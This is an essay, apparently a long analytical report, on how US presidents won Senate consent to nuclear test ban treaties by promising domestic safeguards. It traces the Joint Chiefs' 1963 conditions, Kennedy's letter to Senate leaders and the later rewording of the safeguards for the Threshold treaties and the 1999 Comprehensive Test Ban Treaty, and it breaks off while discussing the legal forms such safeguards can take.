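# Domestic safeguards as the price of ratifying nuclear test ban treaties

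## Nuclear test bans, the two-thirds rule and the idea of a safeguard

A nuclear test ban treaty commits states to give up some or all nuclear explosions. The United States has signed four since 1963. Its constitution lets the president ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, and every vote on a test ban has involved a domestic bargain. Presidents and senators promised to keep testing in whatever way the treaty still allowed, to fund the weapons laboratories, to stay ready to resume testing, or to monitor other countries more closely. American officials call these promises safeguards.

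### What a test is for

By its own count the United States set off 1,054 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them at its site in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). (The Service is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.)

Designers used most of these explosions to develop new weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Los Alamos Nuclear Test Program*, a brochure from the years of underground testing, describes the routine. Physicists calculated how a device should behave. Crews drilled a hole 600 to 2,200 feet deep and lowered a rack carrying the device and its instruments. They packed the hole with gravel, sand and epoxy to hold in the radioactive gas, then fired the device from a control post several miles away. Detectors on the rack measured the gamma rays, x-rays and neutrons. Drillers later brought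 up radioactive debris for chemists to analyse, and the physicists corrected their calculations.

The military also wanted to know what a nuclear explosion does to equipment. In "effects tests", it exposed missile nose cones, warheads and satellites to the radiation from a blast, usually in a mined tunnel. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of Congress, reported in *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* that preparing a test could take a year of digging, in three shifts a day, to clear a million cubic feet of rock.

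A weapon already in service may also turn out to have a safety problem or a lower yield than its designers intended. Yield is the energy released, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Engineers can use one test to confirm the problem and another to show that the repair works. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2023), the Defense Department's handbook includes both among the purposes of past tests.

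Warhead faults carry great weight in the politics of test bans, because a senator who gives up testing for good will want to know how anyone would find out that a warhead had stopped working. Yet according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's slides on the history of testing (2021), most tests served to advance weapons design, and only a handful checked the reliability of weapons in the stockpile. The laboratory's older brochure, written while it still had a test programme to explain to the public, gives reliability a much larger place. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since a test of a new design also checks the physics behind the old ones. Still, the count suggests that a country under a ban mainly loses new designs, which is what many supporters of a ban want.

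### Why governments wanted limits

Pressure for a test ban first arose in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in the open air and the radioactive fallout provoked protests around the world, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) recounts.

In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy (1963) added two strategic reasons. A ban would slow the arms race and make it harder for more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Kennedy also argued that a ban favoured the United States, which was ahead. It had the most experience of underground testing, and without a ban its rivals could test in the atmosphere and develop weapons more cheaply and quickly than they could underground. He assured senators, whose consent the treaty needed, that it "does not halt American nuclear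 progress".

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing by mutual agreement in late 1958. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it then set off 45 explosions in 65 days. The United States responded with an underground test in September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Los Alamos concluded that the Soviets had spent the pause preparing to test. Anyone in Washington who agreed would want a guarantee that the United States would not be caught unprepared again.

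Negotiators in Moscow in July 1963 began with a ban on all tests but, like their predecessors, could not agree on how to monitor underground explosions, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. It also allowed American laboratories to continue testing underground.

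### The treaties and their votes

The later treaties restricted explosions that the 1963 treaty had allowed. The two Threshold treaties capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. One covers weapon tests, and the other covers explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, so that nobody could pass off a large weapon test as engineering. The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size.

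| Treaty | What it bans | Signed | Senate vote | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 1963 | 80–19 (24 September 1963) | In force since October 1963 |
| Threshold treaties (Threshold Test Ban Treaty; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty) | Underground explosions above 150 kilotons | 1974; 1976 | 98–0 (25 September 1990) | In force since 1990 |
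| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) | All nuclear explosions | 1996 | 48–51, one "present" (13 October 1999) | Not in force |

The Senate approved the treaties that let the laboratories keep testing weapons underground and rejected the one that did not. That difference alone may not explain the results, because three votes are a very small sample and the Senate of 1999 differed from the earlier ones in many ways besides the treaty it was considering.

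The CTBT has an unusually demanding rule for taking effect. It enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it, however many other states support it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the 44 are the members of the Geneva disarmament conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect. Tonga was the latest to ratify, on 7 July (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026).

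Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in November 2023. Older lists also name Indonesia, which has since ratified. Even if the Senate consented, the treaty could not enter into force until eight other governments ratified it.

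In the meantime, the big powers have chosen not to test. The United States has not tested since September 1992. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had given instructions to start testing again "on an equal basis" with other countries, but the energy secretary quickly denied any such plan. James Lindsay wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that no test had taken place eleven months later. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017.

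### Why 34 senators can stop a treaty

The two-thirds rule dates from the Constitutional Convention of 1787. According to the U.S. Senate's history of the clause, the delegates first agreed that the president should make treaties with the Senate's advice and consent, and then added the requirement that two-thirds of the senators present concur.

The Congressional Research Service explains the modern procedure in *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The president sends the treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can report it to the full chamber or take no action. If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a resolution of ratification, the text by which they give their consent. They can attach conditions to the resolution by simple majority, but passing it requires two-thirds. If the Senate consents, the president still decides whether to ratify, but ratifying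 means accepting the conditions.

When all 100 senators are present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. If the senators are ranked from most supportive of the treaty to most hostile, the deciding vote belongs to the 67th, called the pivotal senator, rather than to the 51st, as it would under a simple majority. One party rarely holds 67 seats, so the pivotal senator usually comes from the party opposing the president.

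*Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999), in the Congressional Record, shows that Senator Robert Byrd answered "present" instead of yes or no on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so his answer hurt the treaty as much as a no. The treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed. In 1963, with 99 senators voting, the Limited Test Ban Treaty received 80 votes, 14 more than the 66 it needed.

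A blocking minority can often stop a treaty without a vote. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification of the CTBT "immediately and aggressively". Ellen Tauscher, then a senior State Department official, said that the administration would not try until it believed the treaty could pass, and the vote never took place under Obama.

Few senators can judge for themselves whether a warhead will work in twenty years or whether another country could hide a small explosion, so they rely on the judgment of others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, advise on military need. The directors of the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) assess the condition of the warheads, and by law they now send an assessment to the president and Congress every year. The intelligence agencies judge what other countries are doing and how much cheating the United States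 would detect.

These witnesses know the most, and several of them also run the programmes that a ban would cut. Their warnings may still be correct, but when they name a risk they are often well placed to propose the remedy, which may be a larger budget for their own institution. A senator who wants to vote yes will find it hard to do so over their objections.

### What counts as a safeguard

The standard account of safeguards is the Congressional Research Service's June 2009 report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, which discusses how they might figure in a new debate. It defines them as measures the United States can "take unilaterally within the treaty to protect its nuclear security". The president and Congress can therefore put them in place without another government's agreement and without breaking the treaty's terms. The Joint Chiefs first asked for safeguards in 1963 to make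 up for the disadvantages and risks they saw in the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

The more testing a treaty bans, the less a safeguard can offer. In 1963 the first safeguard was a vigorous programme of underground tests, which the treaty allowed. A comprehensive ban rules out such tests, so President Clinton's list of safeguards for the CTBT began with stockpile stewardship, a programme for maintaining and assessing warheads without exploding them.

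Safeguards are distinct from treaty verification, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because every list of safeguards includes better monitoring. Verification serves all of a treaty's members. The CTBT's monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete, and over 90 percent already operate. The network detects shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles, and every signatory can see the data. A monitoring safeguard is US funding for the country's own detection research and intelligence, and the United States can keep the results to itself. Congress can increase a research budget in a year, whereas the Reagan administration had to negotiate new protocols with Moscow when it wanted stronger verification for the Threshold treaties.

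A safeguard binds the American government and leaves the other parties' rights as they were. It changes neither the treaty's text nor US obligations under it, even when the Senate writes it into the resolution of ratification as a binding condition. If the Senate amends the text, the president has to reopen negotiations and win the other parties' approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) points out that this is so hard with many parties that such amendments are unlikely to succeed. A reservation leaves the text alone but changes US obligations under the treaty, and other countries may object to it.

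In a test ban debate, safeguards are commitments that a government makes to domestic skeptics of the treaty. They are different from the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which are inspections and accounting of nuclear material to check that countries are not diverting it from civil uses to weapons.

According to the 2009 report, presidents offer safeguards rather than simply arguing for a treaty because debate often fails to change votes, whereas bargaining often succeeds. Some undecided senators may want one more reason to vote yes. Others may want political cover, or may see a chance to extract a commitment they wanted anyway. This explanation is plausible and fits the 1963 vote. But in 1999 the Senate accepted a full set of safeguards without dissent and then rejected the treaty, so agreement on safeguards is clearly not enough to secure ratification.

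Opponents can also demand so much that the treaty's supporters no longer think it worth having. A senator who sees the CTBT as a step towards disarmament may balk at a promise to sustain the weapons complex indefinitely, and a concession that wins the 67th vote doesn't help if it loses one of the other 66. Anyone putting together such a package has to work out what it must permit or fund for a restraint to be accepted at home, and how much it can permit or fund before the restraint no longer limits anything.

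## Finding out whose consent is needed: the Joint Chiefs and the Senate in 1963

President Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs to get the Limited Test Ban Treaty through the Senate in the summer of 1963, although the Chiefs had no vote there. The administration therefore had to know what they feared, and many of their fears came from the last time the United States had stopped testing.

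### The moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The nuclear powers rushed through more tests first, and the pause took hold only seven months later, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). (CNA is a nonprofit research organisation.)

No country signed an agreement to pause testing. Jacobson and Stein's history *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), based partly on interviews with many of the participants, recounts that the Soviet Union set off two more small devices in the first days of November, after test ban talks had opened in Geneva. President Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its pledge, but he continued the pause "for the time being". At the end of 1959 he declared the country free to resume testing if it gave notice first. It did not resume,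 and the pause lasted almost three years.

The Soviet Union ended the pause in testing in September 1961 with a series of tests, one of which exceeded 50 megatons and remains the largest ever. Jacobson and Stein think preparations must have been well under way by March 1961, when Soviet diplomats returned to the talks in Geneva. They add that the United States could hardly have done the same. A closed government could plan in secret and change its policy suddenly, but an American president who wanted to resume testing faced pressure at home and in the United Nations not to.

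Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and led the argument for the treaty, thought people had read too much into this episode. According to the Congressional Record for 11 September 1963, he told the Senate that the two sides had only exchanged statements of intention, so the Soviet Union had not broken a treaty. He said the American laboratories had added staff during the pause, and the United States had tested underground within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion.

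Fulbright was right about underground tests, but the slow recovery had come in atmospheric testing, which the country was about to give up. The balance of technology had also shifted. Jacobson and Stein judge that the United States apparently led in every class of nuclear weapon in 1958, and that by 1963 the Soviet Union led in the largest.

### What the Joint Chiefs wanted

The Chiefs turned against a test ban between 1961 and 1963. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, James Goodby, who worked on the test ban as a member of the agency's staff, recalls that the Chiefs supported a comprehensive treaty in April 1961. In August 1962 they were lukewarm about a revised version but supported a limited ban. By April 1963 they opposed any treaty that did not allow the United States to test below some threshold of detection. In July, speaking as heads of their own services,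 they declared that even the limited treaty was against the national interest.

Goodby also mentions that hardly anyone in 1962 expected Moscow to accept a limited ban. The Chiefs therefore risked very little by supporting one then. Their objections hardened as a ban became a real prospect, which is a reason to distrust endorsements given before a treaty looks likely.

Negotiators opened the final talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963. The next day's Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), a top secret paper for the defense secretary, laid down six criteria for a limited ban:

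- Giving up all but underground tests must not significantly weaken the United States relative to the Soviet Union, which must not hold an important technical lead when the treaty took effect.
- Secret Soviet tests must not significantly shift the balance either.
- American underground testing must continue fast enough to ensure progress.
- The United States must stay ready to test in the atmosphere.
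- It must treat reasonable evidence of a banned test as a violation, and be willing to withdraw because of it.
- Withdrawal must be simple and quick.

The Chiefs doubted that the treaty would meet the two conditions about relative strength. It would stop the United States from testing weapons of 10 to 100 megatons, which they believed the Soviets knew more about. American engineers would also lose the chance to learn how a nearby nuclear explosion, including its electromagnetic pulse, affects missiles in hardened silos, and how well missile defences would work. Meanwhile the Soviets might escape detection if they occasionally tested weapons of up to 20 kilotons high over remote parts of the southern hemisphere, or a very large one in outer space.

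In the memorandum, the Chiefs also made a shrewd point about the difficulty of proving a violation. Unless it was flagrant, American experts would first have to agree that it had happened. The government would then need evidence it could show to the world, and it would have to prove enough harm to its security to resist friendly countries urging it to overlook the violation. The right to withdraw from a treaty is less useful if the government cannot prove that it has grounds to do so.

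The Joint Chiefs concluded that the treaty would be "militarily disadvantageous", though they could not say by how much, and that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. They did see some merit in it, because the United States had more experience of underground testing and continued tests would keep the laboratories busy and their key scientists employed.

Four weeks later the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August, reduced the criteria to four. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any militarily important technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful cheating must not seriously upset the balance of power. Withdrawal must be uncomplicated. If the treaty did not fully meet the conditions on technology and cheating,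 it must offer "adequate compensatory advantages elsewhere".

That last condition was new to the list, although the July paper had hinted at it. The Chiefs had also dropped two of the July criteria, continued underground testing and readiness to test in the atmosphere. They still wanted both, but now described them as closely related matters rather than criteria for the treaty. This was sensible, because no treaty text could provide either one. The Chiefs had separated the terms they wanted in the treaty from the promises they wanted from their own government, and those promises became the safeguards.

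The Chiefs then compared American and Soviet weapons technology. The Soviet Union was ahead in high-yield weapons, about even with the United States in the middle range, and somewhat behind at lower yields. (Censors have removed the yields from the published text.) There was evidence that the Soviets were further along in missile defence, but American development did not depend on atmospheric tests, so the treaty would make little difference to the gap. The United States was probably ahead in small battlefield weapons, though the Chiefs warned that the Soviets might have tested some undetected.

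The Joint Chiefs forecast that if both sides kept the treaty, the United States could not catch up in high-yield weapons, while the Soviets could probably close the gap in low-yield ones by testing underground. By that account, the treaty failed or nearly failed the Chiefs' first criterion.

The Joint Chiefs gave two reasons for accepting the treaty despite its technical disadvantages. First, they said that they had never thought it important to acquire the very large weapons the treaty would rule out, and that the United States was clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. Second, they argued that the possible political gains were important enough to "offset the foreseeable technological disadvantages". They thought the treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and, if most countries signed it, might slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

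So the country's senior officers judged the treaty a technical loss but supported it on diplomatic grounds. An opponent could fairly have asked what made them experts on relations between Moscow and Beijing, and what had changed since July. Part of what changed may be that American diplomats had signed the treaty on 5 August, after which rejecting it would have had its own drawbacks. Jacobson and Stein report that General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, would probably have opposed the treaty if it had not already been signed.

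The Chiefs' most serious reservation was about morale. They feared "a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance" and make Americans and their allies less willing to keep paying for defence. This could happen even if Moscow complied fully with a treaty, so better detectors would not help. Visible spending, testing and laboratory work might.

The Chiefs asked for four safeguards. The United States should conduct "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing underground nuclear test programs". It should maintain modern laboratories, with research programmes that would attract and keep scientists. It should keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric testing promptly if national security required it or the Soviets abandoned the treaty. And it should improve its ability to detect violations and to follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work. The Chiefs considered the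 risks acceptable if adequate safeguards were in place.

### The hearings

The Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearings on the day of the Chiefs' statement. Jacobson and Stein note that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, set off an underground explosion in Nevada the same day. The first safeguard called for such tests to continue.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was among the treaty's main defenders. According to Goodby, McNamara believed that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear technology and that a test ban would help stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. He and the other senior officials conceded to the committee that the treaty carried risks but argued that its advantages outweighed them. They promised more underground tests and stressed that the treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war.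 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, added that if the Soviets abandoned the treaty, the United States would feel free to test at once, even without giving the notice that the withdrawal clause required.

McNamara had little patience with some of the warnings about cheating. Forty years later, he told Kimball and Boese that the military had suggested the Soviets might test behind the moon (*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*).

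The most prominent opponent was Edward Teller, the physicist best known for helping develop the hydrogen bomb. He argued that the United States needed to learn more about the effects of nuclear explosions and could do so only by testing in the atmosphere. He also wanted more tests to prove that existing weapons worked, and more work on defence against intercontinental missiles. The Chiefs had conceded his point about atmospheric testing, which promises of underground tests could not answer, but they disagreed with him over how much it mattered.

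The weapons laboratories were divided over the treaty. John Foster, the director at Livermore, told the committee that it looked disadvantageous on purely technical and military grounds. Norris Bradbury, the director at Los Alamos, supported it on behalf of himself and most of his staff, and thought a vigorous underground testing programme could keep the risks small. Harold Brown, who had run Livermore until 1961 and was now the Pentagon's director of research, also supported it. Jacobson and Stein speculate that Brown's new job had changed his outlook. He had to decide every day whether military projects were worth their cost, while many Livermore scientists did not think cost should count in matters of defence.

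Their guess is worth remembering when choosing witnesses. A laboratory director can say what a ban would stop the laboratory from learning, but someone who has to divide a budget among many programmes may be better placed to judge whether that knowledge is worth its cost.

Eisenhower, by then out of office, recommended ratification on condition that the government put the Chiefs' safeguards into effect. His support mattered because Kennedy needed Republican votes. Eisenhower also suggested a reservation stating that the United States alone would decide which weapons to use against an aggressor.

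The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1 on 3 September. Six days later, the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, a seven-member panel of the Armed Services Committee led by John Stennis of Mississippi, issued a much more critical report. It had been taking testimony on test bans since May. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles of the Strategic Air Command, had told its members that the treaty was not in the country's best interest. The subcommittee predicted "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages" for the United States and was not convinced that the Soviets would suffer comparable ones. It did not recommend how to vote. Stuart Symington signed the report but said he would vote for the treaty, and Leverett Saltonstall dissented, calling its conclusions "overly adverse".

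### Kennedy's letter

Everett Dirksen of Illinois led the Republican minority in the Senate. Early in the summer he offered some offhand opinions about the treaty, several of which he later admitted did not hold up. After that he promised only to take a hard look at it. He gave a long account of what he did next in the Congressional Record for 11 September.

Dirksen had gone to the hearings, met Teller privately and read through a hundred pounds of pamphlets and letters. His office held about 40,000 letters, along with petitions bearing 10,000 names against the treaty, and one caller had scolded him at two in the morning. Everywhere he found people anxious about the same things: how the United States compared with the Soviets in large and small weapons, whether it was ready to test again, and what it would do if they cheated.

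Dirksen first drafted a resolution for both houses of Congress to calm these fears, but never introduced it. After several talks with Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, he decided that any assurance should come from the president. Officials had already given assurances at the hearings, but Dirksen worried that the president might not agree with them. On Monday 9 September the two leaders spent 45 minutes with Kennedy. Dirksen received Kennedy's letter by hand the following evening and read it to the Senate the next day.

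In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four of them correspond to the Chiefs' safeguards, though not word for word.

| The Chiefs' safeguard, 12 August | Kennedy's assurance, 10 September | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests in all areas of military importance | Underground testing "vigorously and diligently carried forward" | Kennedy promised the staff, equipment and funds, but only until a wider treaty became possible |
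| Modern laboratories, with "theoretical and exploratory" programmes to attract and keep scientists | "Strong weapons laboratories in a vigorous program of weapons development" | Weapons development replaced exploratory research, and Kennedy did not mention keeping scientists |
| Facilities and resources to test promptly in the atmosphere if security required it or the Soviets abandoned the treaty | A "posture of readiness" to test in every banned environment, and the right to test in the atmosphere "forthwith" after a Soviet violation | A posture replaced facilities, and Kennedy spelled out only what would follow a breach |
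| Better monitoring "within feasible and practical limits", and continued knowledge of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work | Detection facilities "expanded and improved as required" | Kennedy left out the intelligence on Soviet and Chinese programmes |

Dirksen told the Senate that he had asked in person for the word "forthwith," which directly addressed the memory of 1961. Other changes gave Kennedy more room. Claiming a posture of readiness is easier than producing a working test site with a crew, and an inspector would have trouble proving that a posture had lapsed. Kennedy also kept open the possibility of a comprehensive ban, which would end the tests he was promising.

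His other four assurances had little to do with the Chiefs' list. The treaty would not limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States and its allies. The United States would take "all necessary action" if anyone used Cuba, where Soviet troops remained after the missile crisis of 1962, to get round the treaty. East Germany's signature would not mean that the United States recognised its government. The United States would also continue developing nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, and would seek international agreement if it wanted to use them in the atmosphere.

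Each of these assurances was meant for a particular person or group. The one about war was for Eisenhower, who had used the word "reservation". This bothered Dirksen because the word has a formal meaning in treaty law, so he contacted Eisenhower at Gettysburg and learned that a firm assurance would be enough. Kennedy gave one without having to consult Moscow. The assurance about peaceful explosions was for the Atomic Energy Commission, which counted them among its favourite projects. Those about Cuba and East Germany were for people who distrusted any agreement with the Soviets, whatever it said about testing.

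Kennedy wrote in his letter that he was only restating what his officials had already told the committees, and this was largely true. In his message of 8 August, four days before the Chiefs' statement, he had told the Senate that the laboratories would stay active, underground tests would continue, and the country would be ready to test in the atmosphere. He had also said that joining the treaty would not mean recognising any new regime. The letter therefore required little change in policy. It turned scattered testimony into numbered promises from the president himself, addressed to the leaders of both parties, that senators could quote to their constituents. It did not give the promises the force of law.

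On 13 September the Atomic Energy Commission set off two more underground explosions in Nevada. One reportedly had a yield of a megaton.

### What won the eighty votes

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September with 80 votes in favour, 14 more than it needed, so the safeguards decided the outcome only if at least 15 of those 80 senators would have voted no without them.

No record settles that. Kimball and Boese, who write for the Arms Control Association, a group that favours such treaties, present underground testing and more money for the laboratories as the conditions for the Chiefs' support. They give Kennedy's lobbying equal credit for the result. Jacobson and Stein describe that lobbying in detail. Kennedy feared that Southern Democrats would join Republicans to block the treaty, and he wanted a large majority with no formal reservations. He spoke to key senators individually.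 He encouraged prominent people from both parties to form a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, told them which senators ought to hear from their constituents, and suggested business leaders for them to approach.

Fear of fallout helped build support for the treaty. Glenn Beall, a Maryland Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said that most of the letters he received in favour of the treaty mentioned it. Yet Beall complained that he had not heard conclusive testimony on whether fallout from tests was dangerous, and he asked the government to settle the matter however the vote went. He said that information about safeguards settled his own doubts. After some witnesses questioned whether the safeguards were adequate, he and other committee members asked the administration for details, received them, and took them as assurance that work on the nuclear arsenal would go on "unhampered".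 In Beall's case, at least, the safeguards seem to have served their purpose of winning support for the treaty.

Vance Hartke, an Indiana Democrat, cited Kennedy's assurances on underground testing and readiness, but also said that the treaty would have been useful even if it lasted only a day or a week, because less radioactivity would reach food and children. Dirksen also cited the assurances, along with his party's 1960 platform, which had called for an early end to atmospheric tests, and the propaganda Moscow would make if the Senate rejected a treaty that 89 countries had signed. He ended by saying that he did not want his tombstone to record that he knew what had happened at Hiroshima and "did not take a first step".

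Dirksen might have voted yes for those other reasons even without the letter, though perhaps with less comfort and a reservation attached. But he accompanied his support with a detailed account of how he had raised his constituents' fears with the president and received an answer. Other Republicans could use the same explanation, and the treaty needed their votes because Democrats cast only 55 of the 80 votes in favor.

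The assurances did not persuade 19 senators, who voted against the treaty. Eleven were Democrats and eight were Republicans, and all but four came from the conservative wings of their parties in the South and West. Four of the seven members of the Stennis subcommittee voted no, though they had heard as much about the safeguards as anyone in the Senate. Carl Curtis of Nebraska, who also voted no, asked Dirksen on the floor whether another senator could hear the same testimony and, just as sincerely, reach a different conclusion. Dirksen answered "Absolutely."

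Speeches probably swayed few people for or against the treaty. In the Congressional Record (1963) for 16 September, Jack Miller of Iowa lamented that only a handful of senators had come to hear two outstanding speeches on it, by Stennis and Henry Jackson. Jackson, another member of the subcommittee, voted for the treaty with misgivings.

The safeguards probably mattered most before the debate began, because they won the Chiefs' support. If the Chiefs had kept to their July position, Eisenhower's condition would not have been met, the uniformed military would have been behind the Stennis report, and Beall and Jackson would have faced a much harder choice. The treaty could easily have lost 15 votes. Fear of fallout and Kennedy's campaign gave senators a reason to want a treaty, and may well explain the size of the majority.

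All of this depended on a treaty that did not ban underground testing. In July, the Chiefs still called the limited ban a military disadvantage, but they already thought it less risky than a comprehensive one. Jacobson and Stein conclude that important groups in Washington would not have accepted a complete ban, some because they feared Soviet cheating and some because they wanted to keep testing. By allowing underground tests, the negotiators in Moscow had conceded the main point to those groups before Kennedy wrote to the Senate.

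## Writing the safeguards so that they can be checked

Later presidents and senators who wanted safeguards for the Threshold treaties and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty edited the wording of the Joint Chiefs' four safeguards of 1963. Some of those edits changed the safeguards more than they seem to. Anyone drafting a new set will probably edit the old wording too.

### Four versions of one list

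The Congressional Research Service collected the texts of the safeguards in its 2009 report. Clinton's list dates from August 1995, and he repeated it almost word for word when he sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997.

| Subject | 1963, Joint Chiefs | 1990, Senate declaration | 1997, Clinton | 1999, Senate amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve weapons | "Effective and continuing" underground tests to improve weapons, within treaty limits | Stockpile stewardship, including "effective and continuing experimental programs" | As in 1997 |
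| Laboratories | Modern facilities, and programmes that "will attract, retain" and use scientists | As in 1963 | As in 1963 | Programmes "designed to attract, retain" and use scientists |
| Readiness | Facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests "promptly" | "Basic capability" to resume any test a treaty prohibits | The same, for tests the CTBT prohibits | As in 1997 |
| Monitoring | Better detection of violations, "within feasible and practical limits" | Research to improve treaty monitoring | Continued research | As in 1997 |
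| Intelligence | Knowledge of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work (in the monitoring safeguard) | A separate safeguard, covering nuclear programmes worldwide | As in 1990 | As in 1990 |
| Withdrawal | None | None | President "would be prepared to withdraw" if officials lost confidence in a critical warhead type | President "shall" withdraw on determining that tests are necessary |

The testing safeguard changed most. In 1990 "effective" replaced "comprehensive, aggressive", presumably because nobody could promise a comprehensive programme under a 150-kiloton cap. The aim in 1990 was still to improve weapons, whereas Clinton's was only to maintain confidence in existing ones. Oddly, the laboratory safeguard kept its reference to "continued progress in nuclear technology" in all four versions.

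That safeguard barely changed in 36 years, except that the 1999 amendment replaced programmes that "will" attract and retain scientists with programmes "designed to" do so. If the scientists all left, the government would have broken the older promise but could argue that it had kept the newer one. The senators may not have intended this, but they were turning the safeguards into legal obligations at the time, and a careful lawyer would prefer to commit the government to making an effort rather than achieving a result.

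In 1976, President Ford dropped the word "promptly" from the readiness safeguard and settled for a "basic capability" to test in the atmosphere. This made the safeguard harder to check, because an auditor can ask how many months "promptly" means but would struggle to decide what counts as "basic".

The 1990 safeguards separated intelligence from monitoring and gave each job to people who could be held accountable for it. Seismologists and other specialists look for explosions, while the intelligence agencies follow foreign weapons programmes.

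The withdrawal safeguard was new because the CTBT banned all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Under the earlier treaties, if a warhead developed a serious fault, the laboratories could test a repair underground. Under the CTBT, the country would first have to leave the treaty. In 1995 Clinton spoke of losing confidence in a weapon's "safety and reliability", but in 1997 he changed this to "safety or reliability", so that losing confidence in either would be enough to invoke the safeguard.

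### The Senate approves the Threshold treaties

The 1990 version accompanied the only test ban treaties that the Senate has approved unanimously. American officials had signed the treaties in 1974 and 1976, planning to check Soviet compliance with seismometers outside the Soviet Union and estimate each explosion's yield from the size of its shock wave. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) recounts that successive administrations found these estimates too uncertain and suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

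Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The protocols let each country inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, each could also place seismometers in the other country and measure the shock wave in the ground as close as 35 feet from the explosion.

These triggers were set well below the 150-kiloton limit to make it harder to hide a larger test. If the Soviets set off a 300-kiloton test in a huge cavity to muffle the seismic signal, they would now have to make it look smaller than 35 kilotons. Otherwise, inspectors would be entitled to visit and would find the cavity. The committee reported that digging one would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take years, and no witness from the executive branch expected the Soviets to try. The committee also reviewed the old suspicions with better knowledge of the geology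 of the Soviet test sites. It ruled out any major violation and concluded that the Soviets had either kept to the limit or slightly exceeded it a few times.

On 25 September the Senate consented by 98 votes to 0, subject to a declaration that there should be safeguards against "unexpected political or technical events affecting the military balance". The safeguards were to be "an important ingredient" in decisions about national security programmes and budgets.

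We cannot tell from the unanimous vote how many senators the safeguards persuaded. The treaties would very likely have passed without a safeguards declaration, because the protocols had dealt with the main objection and the treaties did little to hinder the weapons programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought that tests below 150 kilotons could meet most Soviet needs, and the same was probably true of American needs.

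The declaration's promise of continuing tests lasted two years. It did not prevent Congress from using a spending bill in 1992 to halt underground testing for nine months. Bush signed the bill on 2 October, and the United States has not tested since.

### Whom each legal form binds

A safeguard can take at least four forms, and they differ in whom they bind and for how long.

Military testimony can put conditions for supporting a treaty on record, but it cannot bind the president or Congress. General Henry Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, told senators in October 1999 that the Chiefs supported the CTBT "with the safeguards package". His statement gave the Chiefs grounds to complain if the government did not provide the safeguards, but the next chairman may want something else.

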